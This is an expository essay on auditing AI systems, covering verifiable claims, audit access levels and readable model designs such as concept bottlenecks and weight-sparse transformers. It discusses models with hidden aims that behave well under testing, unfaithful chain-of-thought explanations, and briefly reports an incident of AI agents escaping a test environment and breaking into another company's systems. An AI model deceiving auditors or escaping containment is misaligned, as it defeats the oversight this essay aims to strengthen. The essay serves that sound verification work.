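# Human-Auditable AI Systems and Whether Inspection Can Support Social Coordination

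## The proposal and the background it needs

A human-auditable AI system is designed so that people outside the company that made it can test specific claims about it, with resources they can spare and some idea of how often the test gives a wrong result. The subject covers both the engineering needed to build and examine such systems and their possible social benefits. Advocates expect that companies, governments and citizens will find it easier to make and keep agreements if they can check one another's claims about AI.

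Suppose an AI company has a new model ready for release. It tells the regulator and its closest rival that the model has no hidden aim, meaning a goal that the model pursues while behaving well in tests. It also says that it trained the model within a limit on computing power that the two companies had agreed on. The regulator has to decide whether to allow the release, and the rival has to decide whether to keep to the limit itself. Neither can check these claims, because the regulator has only the results of tests that the company designed and ran, and the rival has only a press release. Even if both claims are true, the regulator may hold back a safe model, and the rival may break the agreement because it suspects that it is the only one keeping it.

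The two statements are hard to verify for different reasons. The company knows how much computing power it used, but outsiders do not, because the records are on its servers. Even an honest company, however, may not know whether its model has a hidden aim. Noema's *AI Must Explain Itself*, a magazine article on explainable AI, gives the same two reasons for calling machine-learning systems black boxes: some run on proprietary code, and some perform computations too complex for even their makers to follow. Inspecting the servers would overcome the secrecy but not the complexity, since an inspector with every file might understand the model no better than its engineers do.

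The imagined limit resembles a real one. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model (one at the leading edge of capability) to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic set this limit for itself rather than agreeing it with a rival. To check it, an outsider would have to know which models count, the day their training ended, and what Anthropic's staff and software did with them over the next two weeks. In October the company had agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices, so such a check is at least conceivable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that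 14 days is far too little; Amodei's own post recommended 60 to 90. An audit can show whether Anthropic kept its promise, but not whether 14 days is long enough.

### Where the idea comes from

The parts of this proposal are older than modern AI. Accountants audit company books, airliners carry flight data recorders, and nuclear plant operators argue for their plants' safety in structured documents that a regulator can scrutinize. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) was probably the first full statement of the idea for AI. The report grew out of a 2019 workshop in San Francisco and has 59 authors from companies, universities and policy institutes.

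Brundage and colleagues were dissatisfied with statements of principle. More than 80 AI organisations had published ethics statements by then, and outsiders were poorly placed to tell whether anyone followed them. They compared AI with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that surround it, rather than its publicity about safety. For AI they proposed to begin with verifiable claims, which they define as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed with evidence and arguments. Such claims need not be certain, but they must be precise, and the paper's own examples vary a good deal in precision. An examiner can use a log to check whether a company kept its promise to follow a data protocol it had already specified, but a promise to act in line with society's interests is too vague to check.

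The proposal uses a format from safety engineering, in which a claim states a property of the system, evidence such as test results or design records supports the claim, and an argument explains why the evidence is relevant to it. For the claim that a system has no hidden aim, the evidence might be ten thousand test conversations without a deception. The weak part of this case is the argument, which would have to explain why good behaviour in those conversations carries over to conversations nobody tried.

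The report's ten recommendations covered institutions (outside auditing, the sharing of incidents), software (logs of how developers build and run a system, tools for looking inside it) and hardware (secure chips, exact measurement of computing power). Much of this did not yet exist, and the report acknowledged that nobody had established techniques for auditing AI systems. It also acknowledged that being able to verify claims would not by itself make AI development responsible, because some important claims cannot be verified and because governments and standards bodies would still have to give developers a reason to behave well. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) condensed and updated the report for the journal *Science* and added the condition that developers should be able to earn trust if they are trustworthy. A procedure that made every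 developer look good would not help others decide which ones to trust.

Later work has narrowed the idea and made it more demanding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines its subject as rigorous third-party verification of leading developers' safety and security claims, together with ongoing evaluation against standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. Developers still have much influence over when such assessments happen, what they cover and what is made public. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) requires any claim about an AI agent (a system that acts through software tools as well as answering questions) to specify its policy, its scope, the records that would settle it and who writes those records before anyone can check it. "No hidden aim" fails this test as worded because it does not specify which version of the model it covers or what finding would refute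 it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called embedding evaluators in AI companies the key step towards making any commitment to slow down verifiable.

### What a neural network is, and why it is hard to read

Nearly all the AI systems at issue are neural networks, which are very large arithmetic procedures. A neural network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture or codes for the word fragments in a sentence, and passes them through layers of simple units. In the basic design, each unit multiplies every number it receives by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. A common rule outputs zero if the sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. The unit's output is called its activation.

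If a unit has the inputs 2 and 1 and the weights 0.5 and −3, the sum is 1 − 3 = −2, so the activation is 0. If the second weight is −0.5 instead, the sum is 0.5, which the unit passes to the next layer. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, does similar calculations with billions of weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. While people use the model, the activations change with every input, but the weights ordinarily stay fixed.

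A training program sets the weights automatically. It starts from random values, gives the network a stretch of text, and compares the network's prediction of the next fragment with the real one. It then works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have improved the prediction, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then train the model further with examples and scores that favour useful answers and the refusal of dangerous requests. The procedure does not record why any weight has the value it has. It also rewards behaviour, and different inner tendencies can produce the same behaviour, so a hidden aim is a serious possibility to rule out even if no one intended it.

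An inspector of ordinary software can look for the line of code that refuses a withdrawal when the account is empty, but a neural network has no such line. One unit may respond to several unrelated things, and one idea may be spread over many units, so a person can have every weight and activation and still not know what the model is doing. Interpretability is the study of what these internal computations represent and do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists how well people can look inside a model as one of the factors that determine whether they lose control of it. Different people need different things from such an inspection. Brundage and colleagues pointed out that a regulator may want to understand a model's behaviour over the whole range of inputs, while a layperson wants the reason for one decision in their own case.

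The obvious alternative to inspecting a model's internals is to test its behaviour. Testing finds faults, but it covers only a sample of possible inputs. An image classifier can score very well on ordinary photographs and then misread one that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice. A hidden aim is even harder to detect by testing, because a model that had one would behave well during the tests.

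Auditors can also examine a language model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. A model writes a fragment at a time, and each fragment becomes part of the input for the next, so it can write down intermediate results and use them. Given the problem 17 × 24, for example, it may write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then answer 408. The chain of thought appeals to auditors because it is in ordinary language, and a plan to deceive might appear there explicitly. But the same weights generate both the chain of thought and the answer, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the chain of thought contains the real reasons for the answer.

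### The three roles in an audit

An audit is an examination, by someone other than the system's maker, of whether a stated claim about the system is true. The developer makes the system and the claim. The auditor examines the claim. The relying party is the person, company or government that must decide whether to act on it. (Auditability is then, roughly, a system's openness to such examination; Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, speak of its capacity for independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards.)

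In the opening case, the regulator and the rival are both relying parties. A regulator with legal powers might do the auditing itself. The rival could hardly do so, because no company will open its servers to a competitor, and antitrust law may restrict the exchange even if both are willing. The developer cannot simply publish everything either. Brundage and colleagues accept that developers have justifiable worries about commercial secrets, personal data and systems that others could misuse, though they add that the same worries can encourage a developer to evade scrutiny. An auditor can instead examine the restricted material and then either vouch for the claim or, as Avin and colleagues describe, release the information in anonymous or aggregated form.

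This mostly shifts the problem of trust, because the relying party must now take the auditor's word instead of the developer's. Avin and colleagues say that auditing adds to trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has real consequences. Much then depends on who the auditor is and who pays. The 2020 report lists as options an independent body with government power to impose sanctions, several agencies within one government, private expert firms, and internal auditing followed by publication of some of the results. Under the last option the developer judges itself, which would give a suspicious rival little assurance.

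### Coordination problems

A coordination problem is a situation in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose, and all of them can end up with a result that none of them wanted. For example, two AI companies might each want three more months of safety testing. Each would gladly wait if the other did, but fears losing its customers by waiting alone. Since neither can see what the other is doing, both release early. They would both wait, without any change in what they want, if each had a good reason to believe the other would too.

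In a less comfortable version, each company might prefer to release early even if it knew the other was waiting, because a head start is worth most when the rival is standing still. Knowing that the other will wait is then not enough to make a company wait, and could even tempt it to release. A penalty, such as a fine or the rival's retaliation, has to deter cheating, and the audit makes cheating visible so that the penalty can follow. A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to believe because a breach would be seen or would leave the promiser worse off. People who are hopeful about auditable AI tend to switch between these two versions, and it matters a great deal which one describes the companies and states concerned.

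Accident reporting is a small-scale example of the problem. All AI developers would learn from each other's accident reports, but a developer that reports an accident bears the damage to its reputation alone. Avin and colleagues observe that it has even less reason to report if it cannot trust its competitors to do the same. Brundage and colleagues fear the same pattern in safety work generally, a race to the bottom in which developers sacrifice safety, security, privacy or fairness for a competitive edge.

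Arms control is the same problem, but with no authority above the parties to enforce agreements. States that assume others are secretly cheating have a motive to cheat too. Verification helps, but Brundage and colleagues list it as only one of the conditions that favour success, along with a clear line between permitted and forbidden weapons, a weapon whose horror outweighs its military value, and a small number of states whose consent is necessary. In the early twentieth century, states sincerely wanted to restrain the use of submarines and poison gas, but they failed to do so in wartime.

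### The argument in four premises

The case for auditable AI as an aid to cooperation depends on four premises, which the following sections test in turn.

1. Developers can build AI systems for human audit at a tolerable capability cost, that is, without giving up too much performance, computing power or time.
2. Audits can establish the claims that matter, including hard ones such as the absence of a hidden aim.
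3. Developers and auditors can make the results believable to others at a lower verification cost, which counts everything that both sides spend or give up to establish a claim, exposed secrets included.
4. Parties who can believe one another coordinate better.

Amodei has asserted something close to the fourth premise for his own industry. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as expecting voluntary work between companies on common standards to "go better with the verifiability provided by permanent embedded evaluators". He is an interested party, and his forecast assumes that the evaluators can verify the right things.

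Some claims depend on these premises more than others do. An agreed limit on computing power might be checkable without anyone understanding the model. Brundage and colleagues note that a chip can perform only a finite and known number of operations per second, and that chip makers need physical materials which others can count and track, whereas code and trained models can be copied at almost no cost. They describe their ideas for using this in arms control as exploratory, and expect major practical difficulties. To check the claim that a model has no hidden aim, an auditor has to learn something about the model itself, from its behaviour, its written reasoning or its internal workings, so this claim depends mostly on the first two premises.

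## What it means for humans to be able to audit an AI system

Whether an audit works depends on more than the system. The company in the opening case might convince an auditor that it kept to its limit on computing power, yet be unable to convince the same auditor that its model has no hidden aim. A team with a month inside the company might settle a question that a team with a customer account could not. It is therefore more exact to treat auditability as a relation with five places:

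- the claim, a statement precise enough that some finding would refute it;
- the auditor, with particular skills and tools;
- the access, meaning what the auditor may query, read or ask about;
- the budget of time, money, staff, queries and computing power;
- the two error rates, which are the chance of passing the claim if it is false and the chance of rejecting it if it is true.

An AI system is auditable for a particular claim if an auditor with a given level of access and budget can test the claim at error rates acceptable to whoever relies on the audit.

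Suppose the claim is that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in fewer than one in 1,000 ordinary conversations. An auditor who can only query the model tests it on conversations drawn at random from the kinds that customers have, and rejects the claim after a single dangerous answer. If the true rate is one in 1,000, the claim is barely false, and the chance of seeing no dangerous answer in n conversations is 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 2,995 conversations. But if the true rate is one in 10,000, the claim is true, and a test of that length rejects it about 26% of the time. With 10,000 conversations and a rule that tolerates up to four dangerous answers, the chance of accepting the false claim falls to about 3%, and the chance of rejecting the true one falls to about 0.4%. If the number of conversations is fixed, the auditor can reduce one error only by increasing the other. The calculation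 assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does with customers, which is in doubt if the model may have a hidden aim.

Real audits are rarely specified so completely. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions they had agreed on with the company beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. We know from this description who the auditors were, what they asked, what they could see and how long they had, but not how likely they were to miss something.

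Access and budget should be specified separately because an auditor can sometimes use more of one to make up for less of the other. Goyal and colleagues varied model access, the number of queries and the auditor's computing power independently, and found that these resources were partly interchangeable. A developer that refuses to show its weights might therefore partly compensate by allowing more queries.

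### Other definitions

Verma and colleagues define auditability as the characteristics, processes and design features of a system and the organisation around it that make an audit possible, including traceable data, documentation and access to logs. This definition has the advantage of covering how a developer works as well as what it has built. They accept that a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable. However, their definition sets no limit on how much an audit may cost or how often it may be wrong.

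It also gives an odd result in their own example of failed auditability. COMPAS is a commercial program that the US justice system has used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, and its maker keeps the formula secret. Journalists compared its scores with what defendants later did and found that, among people who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black defendants high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white defendants. The maker disputed the charge of bias. Verma and colleagues call the program unauditable, yet they also call the journalists' work an audit. With five places, these statements do not contradict each other. Journalists who had scores and outcomes could audit COMPAS for a claim about error rates by race, but the program was not auditable for a claim about why one defendant received a particular score, which may be what that defendant most wants to know.

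*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* comes closer to the five-place definition because it attaches auditability to the claim. It also requires a decision rule that is set before any verdict is given. For claims that an agent always followed a policy, its rule allows three verdicts: supported, contradicted and undecidable. An auditor could avoid every error by always answering "undecidable", so a relying party should limit how often the auditor may give that answer, as well as the error rates. The paper adapts its method from professional assurance, in which a practitioner tests a statement against set criteria, but it leaves out sampling and the auditor's independence.

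### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) provides the usual terms for access, most of which come from software testing.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Run test sets and try to provoke bad behaviour |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Use that information to guide the search for failures |
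| De facto white-box | The ability to run any computation on the model, but not to copy its weights | Almost everything that white-box access allows |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients (how small changes would alter the output) and the ability to train the model further | Study the internals, search for failures efficiently, look for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, deployment details, internal test results | Check how the developer built and tested the system |

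One reason to give auditors more than query access is that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a model never fails. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' political views. An auditor with query access can collect conversations and look for flattery, while one who can also see the model's activations can train a small program to tell from them whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no such program succeeds, the model has probably not kept the information it would need to flatter either side, which is better evidence than a set of conversations without flattery. Auditors can also learn from training the model further, because a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo some models' safety training and bring back abilities that the developer tried to remove.

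Outside-the-box access and white-box access are separate, and an auditor can have either without the other. An auditor who has every weight but no documents cannot inspect the training data, while checking the claim about the computing limit requires company records and perhaps no weights. Casper and colleagues also count help from the developer's staff, who know how to get the most out of their model, as outside-the-box access. After METR audited one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour had it known more about METR's approach. But a developer with influence over an audit can also weaken it.

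*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every informative audit needs at least black-box access, because queries give concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, and that such access avoids some of the risks of deeper inspection. This seems right as a minimum. But the paper goes too far in claiming that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. As Casper and colleagues point out, a developer that knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

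### Five properties that are easy to confuse with auditability

Transparency is the availability of information about a system. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) challenges the view, then dominant among legal scholars, that transparency would make automated decisions accountable. They argue that publishing source code is often not enough, because laypeople cannot read it and experts often struggle to predict from it what a program will do. With machine learning, the code shows only the training method, and the decision rule comes from the data.

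People can understand a program's code and still be unable to audit the claim that matters to them. For example, a visa lottery might publish simple code that gives each entrant a random number and awards visas to those with the lowest. Anyone can understand the code, but a second run produces different numbers, so nobody can confirm that the announced winners came from an honest run, or that officials did not repeat the draw until their friends won.

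People can sometimes check that a rule was followed without seeing the rule. A tax office has good reason to hide its rule for choosing whom to investigate, since tax cheats would adapt to it. Kroll and colleagues propose that the office use a cryptographic commitment, which means publishing a scrambled version of the rule before it sees any tax returns, so that it cannot later swap the rule without detection. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, can then show that the committed rule produced a given decision. This assures the taxpayer that the office applied the same rule to everyone.

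In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replies that tools for proving consistency cannot guarantee freedom from bias, because its causes often lie in society rather than in code. Kroll and colleagues partly agree, conceding that a consistently applied rule may still be a bad one. Proving that a system applies a rule consistently therefore doesn't prove that the rule is fair, which requires other tests.

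A system can be auditable without being explainable, that is, without giving reasons for its decisions that people can understand. COMPAS gave no such reasons, yet journalists could audit its error rates. Some definitions of auditability exclude such cases. *TEAS* (2026), a proposed standard for AI in education, requires an auditable system to make its knowledge and reasoning visible. A school might well want this visibility, but if auditability requires it by definition, nobody can audit an opaque system for anything, even to check a claim that its outputs alone would settle.

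Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers used "interpretability" to mean several different things. He describes three kinds of transparency: simulatability (a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time), decomposability (every input, parameter and step has an intuitive meaning) and algorithmic transparency (people understand how the training procedure behaves). He treats post-hoc explanations separately, because they give useful information about a decision without necessarily showing how the model reached it.

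A model can be interpretable in one of these senses and not in another. Linear models, for instance, multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. Lipton argues that a person cannot simulate a linear model with too many inputs, and that its weights can mislead, although people often call linear models easier to interpret than neural networks. In his example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes age and weak immunity.

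Interpretability often helps an auditor. Lipton cites a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die, because hospitals had treated such patients more aggressively. Testing the model on past records would not reveal the danger of using it to decide who gets treatment, since the pattern in those records is real. A doctor who could read the model's rule might notice the danger at once. But a rule can be readable and still not auditable. An applicant may fully understand a bank's ten-line scoring rule but have no way to check that the bank used it in her case.

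Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning, actions or internal states. If a developer monitors its own model well but shares none of the records, outsiders cannot audit the developer's claim that it catches misbehaviour. Conversely, an auditor with trustworthy records of chip use could check how much computing power went into a model even if nobody can monitor it.

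Reproducibility, the ability to repeat a run and get the same result, is also different from auditability, and a system can have either without the other. A neural network with fixed weights and settings can give identical answers every time and still have a hidden aim that no auditor can find. Repeating a draw of numbered balls from a tumbler will usually give a different result, but witnesses can check the balls and watch the draw.

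### Hard cases

When a company publishes all of a large model's weights, outsiders have nearly all the access they could have, apart from the training data and documents. They can confirm that two copies of the model are identical, measure its performance and train it further to look for dangerous abilities. They still cannot read its aims directly from the weights. Publishing the weights therefore lets people audit more claims about the model, but not every claim they care about.

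A decision tree is a model that applies a series of tests, such as whether an applicant's income exceeds a certain sum, and follows a branch according to each result. A tree with a million endpoints would take a person more than a year of working days to read at ten seconds per endpoint. But if the tree is evenly balanced, any single decision passes through only about 20 tests, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Lipton notes this difference between the size of a tree and the length of one path, and suggests that a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The tree still has an advantage for auditing, because an applicant can follow the path of her own case and a simple program can check that no test uses her postcode. That check would not rule out discrimination, since other tests may use information that stands in for the postcode.

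An auditor who relies on fluent explanations that do not match the model's computation will pass more false claims than one who has no explanations. Casper and colleagues report that language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match their actual reasoning. Lipton warns that developers who optimise explanations to satisfy people may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones, and compares this to admissions officers whose talk of "leadership" can disguise racial discrimination. Auditors can test an explanation, however. If a model attributes a refused loan to the applicant's debts, the auditor can remove the debts from the application and see whether the model still refuses. One such test is only a start, because debts may be correlated with other inputs.

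An opaque model with a signed record of every run is in some ways the opposite case, since the record gives good evidence of what the model did and none of why. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* uses the example of an invented firm whose agent emails documents, and which claims that a person approves every external email. The paper narrows this to a claim that every external email sent with an attachment in March fell within a permission that a person had granted beforehand. For one email, the agent's log shows a confirmation in its chat window and the mail gateway shows delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no record of a permission. If the server's log is complete, this email alone contradicts the claim. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, so the verdict is undecidable. To support the claim, the auditor would need evidence that the records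 cover every such email and that each one complied.

Signatures, including those from secure hardware, help show that nobody has altered an entry, but they cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded, which is why the gateway's separate log matters. Kroll and colleagues add that a disclosed log does not guarantee a true picture of what a program did unless outsiders also have the code, the inputs and the full environment in which it ran. Even a complete log of the agent's emails would not show what the agent was trying to achieve.

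### Which humans, and with what help

The sensible reading of "human-auditable" is that experts can check the system with tools, much as financial auditors use software to search a company's accounts. Hardly any useful system would qualify if an ordinary citizen had to be able to check it without help. Kroll and colleagues observe that most people are ill-equipped to review even automated decisions about themselves. Someone who sees only her own case may also miss discrimination, because it shows up in comparisons between people.

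It is difficult to decide how much of a human audit tools may do. Some systems may be so large or so fast that only another AI can examine them. Goyal and colleagues built a modest version of such an AI auditor by training small neural networks to audit other models. For one task, they trained 1,650 simple classifiers that differed in how unequally they treated two groups, then compared the auditor's estimates of this difference in treatment with the true values for classifiers it had not seen. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could measure the auditor's error rates without understanding its internal workings.

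That suggests people can rely on an auditing AI if someone independent of the developer has measured how often it errs on cases similar enough to the one at hand. This condition is hard to meet for hidden aims. Researchers can plant aims in test models and see whether the auditor finds them, but an aim that arises by accident in a much more capable model may leave different traces. If nobody can measure the auditing AI's errors on anything similar, humans have not audited the system, because they are relying on a second model that is as opaque to them as the first.

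Whether humans can audit a system depends on the people who rely on the audit as well as the expert who performs it. Kroll and colleagues distinguish evidence that persuades only a system's maker or operator from evidence that persuades a chosen overseer or the public. They consider the last kind the most effective for accountability, if it is safe to disclose. In the opening case, a confidential report from an auditor the regulator appointed may satisfy the regulator, while the rival company, which cannot see the report, remains suspicious. Neither needs to be able to repeat the tests, but both must be able to understand what claim the auditor tested and how often such a test is wrong, and both need some reason to believe the person reporting the result.

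## Models and systems built from readable parts

An auditor cannot read an ordinary neural network's aims from its weights, so some researchers try to build systems with parts the auditor can read from the start. They have built such parts into the last layer before a model's output, the weights themselves, and the software around a model. One plan would add an explicit description of the world in which the model acts.

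### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck makes a model base its decision on quantities that people have named. Koh and colleagues introduced the design for classification in 2020. To identify a bird in a photograph, one part of the network estimates whether the bird has features such as a hooked beak or black wings, and another part predicts the species from those estimates alone. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the original second part as linear (a weighted sum of the estimates), so an inspector can calculate exactly how much the hooked beak contributed to the prediction. A user can also correct a wrong estimate and see whether the prediction changes. The developer needs training examples labelled with concepts as well as the right answers, and according to *Chat-CBM* (2025), a later variant, the design generally loses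 some accuracy.

The main weakness of the design is leakage, in which information gets past the named concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) points out that a component can predict its concept and still carry other information. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" component that also encodes gender. Suppose it reads 0.91 for articles about women's sport and 0.93 for articles about men's. An auditor would see that "sports" is strongly present in both, but the rest of the model could use the small difference, especially if other components carry the same hint. The auditor could correctly calculate how much the component added to an output and still be wrong about what it represented, which would be a serious mistake if the audit were testing a claim that the model ignores gender.

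Koh and colleagues tried to prevent leakage by training the two parts separately and giving the second part the true concept labels. Almudévar and colleagues add a term to the training objective that penalises a component for keeping information its concept does not need. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the numerical estimates with a written caption of the image, from which a separate text classifier predicts the label. *Chat-CBM* gives the concepts to an existing language model, which makes the prediction. Users can correct, add or remove concepts in ordinary words, but an opaque network again turns those concepts into a prediction.

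The most ambitious language-model version is Steerling-8B, a model with about eight billion parameters from Guide Labs. Madsen and colleagues work there, so the results they report are the maker's own claims. They first built a list of concepts broad enough for general text. A language model tagged 44 million passages, software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, and the language model named the clusters. After filtering and merging, the list had 33,732 labels, including a few small sets that people had specified in advance for things like tone. A smaller model then applied the labels to the training text.

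Steerling-8B produces a list of numbers, h, for each position in a text, and an ordinary model would calculate its next output directly from this list. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + e

Here k is a weighted sum of the named concepts, u is a weighted sum of unnamed concepts that the model formed during training, and e is the remainder. Because the final step is linear, the score of every possible word is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. For example, if the word "goal" has a score of 6, the named concepts might contribute 3.5, the unnamed ones 1.5 and the remainder 1.

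This arithmetic is exact, but it does not guarantee that most of the model's output comes from the readable part. Steerling-8B has about 101,000 unnamed concepts, three for every named one. Guide Labs also kept the remainder because the model performed much worse without it. The company reports that concepts account for about 88% of the model's output scores, but this measure counts named and unnamed concepts together. A model could therefore score well on it while relying mainly on concepts that no auditor can read.

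Guide Labs also tried to prevent leakage. During its main training run, it replaced the model's estimates of the named concepts with the labels, every time at first and half the time later. This should discourage the rest of the model from relying on information hidden in the estimates, though it could still do so when the estimates weren't replaced. In the last third of that run, the overlap between the named and unnamed parts rose sharply, which Madsen and colleagues attribute partly to the smaller role of the labels.

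Guide Labs asked nine annotators to look at the words most characteristic of each of 100 concepts, without seeing the labels. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses, a borderline one in 27%, and noise in 17%. Raters then scored possible names for 34 concepts without knowing where the names came from. They gave the machine-written labels an average of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. These results are fair evidence that the labels suit the training text, but they do not show that a component inside the model represents the concept named by its label. To test this, Guide Labs had another language model compare labels with the words that the corresponding components made more likely. Its average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

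Guide Labs claims that building a model this way reduces its capability only slightly. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, whose makers had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Those models also differ from Steerling-8B in their data and training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the concept layer. Guide Labs tested the layer more directly by training much smaller models with and without it, and concluded that it causes a small loss in performance that does not grow with model size. But the layer made up about 89% of the parameters at the smallest size, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that this raised the smallest models' errors and exaggerated how fast performance improved with computing power. The finding needs confirmation at larger sizes, preferably by someone other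 than Guide Labs.

One way to check what a concept does is to strengthen it artificially and watch the output. Guide Labs tried this with 72 concepts on a version of the model from late in its main training run. Strengthening a concept brought it into the text slightly more than asking for it in words did (1.07 against 0.91 on a two-point scale), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). About a third of the concepts never became active at any strength, a failure that Madsen and colleagues connect with rarer concepts. The company blamed the lack of such interventions in training and later added a phase for them. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested Steerling-8B and an ordinary model on medical tasks, and reports that methods of this kind could not correct models' errors even where the internal representations were nearly perfect. However, the study describes all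 of Steerling-8B's concepts as medical, whereas Guide Labs classifies only 8% of them under medicine, so its account of the model needs some caution.

Even a perfect concept layer would explain only the last step of the calculation. It can show that "football" raised the score of "goal", but the layers below, which determine how active "football" is, are as opaque as in any other model. Madsen and colleagues accept this and do not claim that people can understand the whole model. For the company in the opening case, a hidden aim could lie in those lower layers, where it would influence which concepts become active and when. Only about eight of the labels concern alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

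### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI try to make the calculation itself readable. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code and kept most of the weights at zero. In an ordinary or "dense" network, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each unit has many connections. If a unit has only a few, training has less opportunity to spread one idea across many units, and a person has fewer connections to trace.

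Training begins with a dense network. After each adjustment, the training program keeps the largest weights in each table of weights and sets the rest to zero. It gradually keeps fewer, until only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again because the program still calculates how changing it would affect the error.

The researchers look for the circuit for one task, meaning the part of the network that performs it, by giving each node an on-off switch. A node is a single unit or one of the channels through which units exchange numbers. Switching a node off freezes it at its average value over the training text, so it no longer carries information about the current input. A search procedure then looks for the smallest set of nodes that still performs the task to a fixed standard. Finally, the researchers check that the model still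 performs the task when they freeze everything outside the circuit, and that it fails when they freeze only the circuit.

One of their 20 tasks is to close a piece of quoted text. Python programmers can use single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one unit becomes positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
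2. In a later layer, an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier positions in the text) uses the first unit to locate the mark and copies the value of the second. If the value is positive, the model writes a double mark, and if it is negative, a single one.

A programmer could have written this procedure by hand. On average across the tasks, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall prediction error. But not every part of these circuits is simple. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections with the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only 9. The others may matter when the model processes different text.

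A second circuit gives better evidence that the researchers understood something, because they used it to predict a failure. The task is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The model detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list should dilute the average and make the model predict only one, and it did. They could also cause errors by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Long lists caused the same failure even in dense models of similar ability. An auditor who had only tested the model on short lists would probably have missed the problem with long lists.

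Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. They expect that sparse models will probably never reach the frontier, and they have not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. For a given number of nonzero weights, larger networks were both more capable and easier to interpret, but enlarging the network does not remove the inefficiency.

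A follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tested whether people can explain the weights one at a time. It covered the sparse coding model, a matched sparse and dense pair that other researchers had trained on simple stories, and a small dense language model for comparison. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the dense ones. Most weights in a sparse model are zero and need no explanation, so most of the model is readable in this narrow sense.

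A model built from readable parts can still be too complex to understand as a whole. If an auditor could understand one weight every ten seconds, ten million nonzero weights would take about 14 working years, and the auditor would still not know how they combine. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of three circuits, which they had picked because they looked simple. They expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and they accept that some behaviour may have no simple description. Software summaries of the circuits might help, but the auditor would have to know how often the summaries were wrong.

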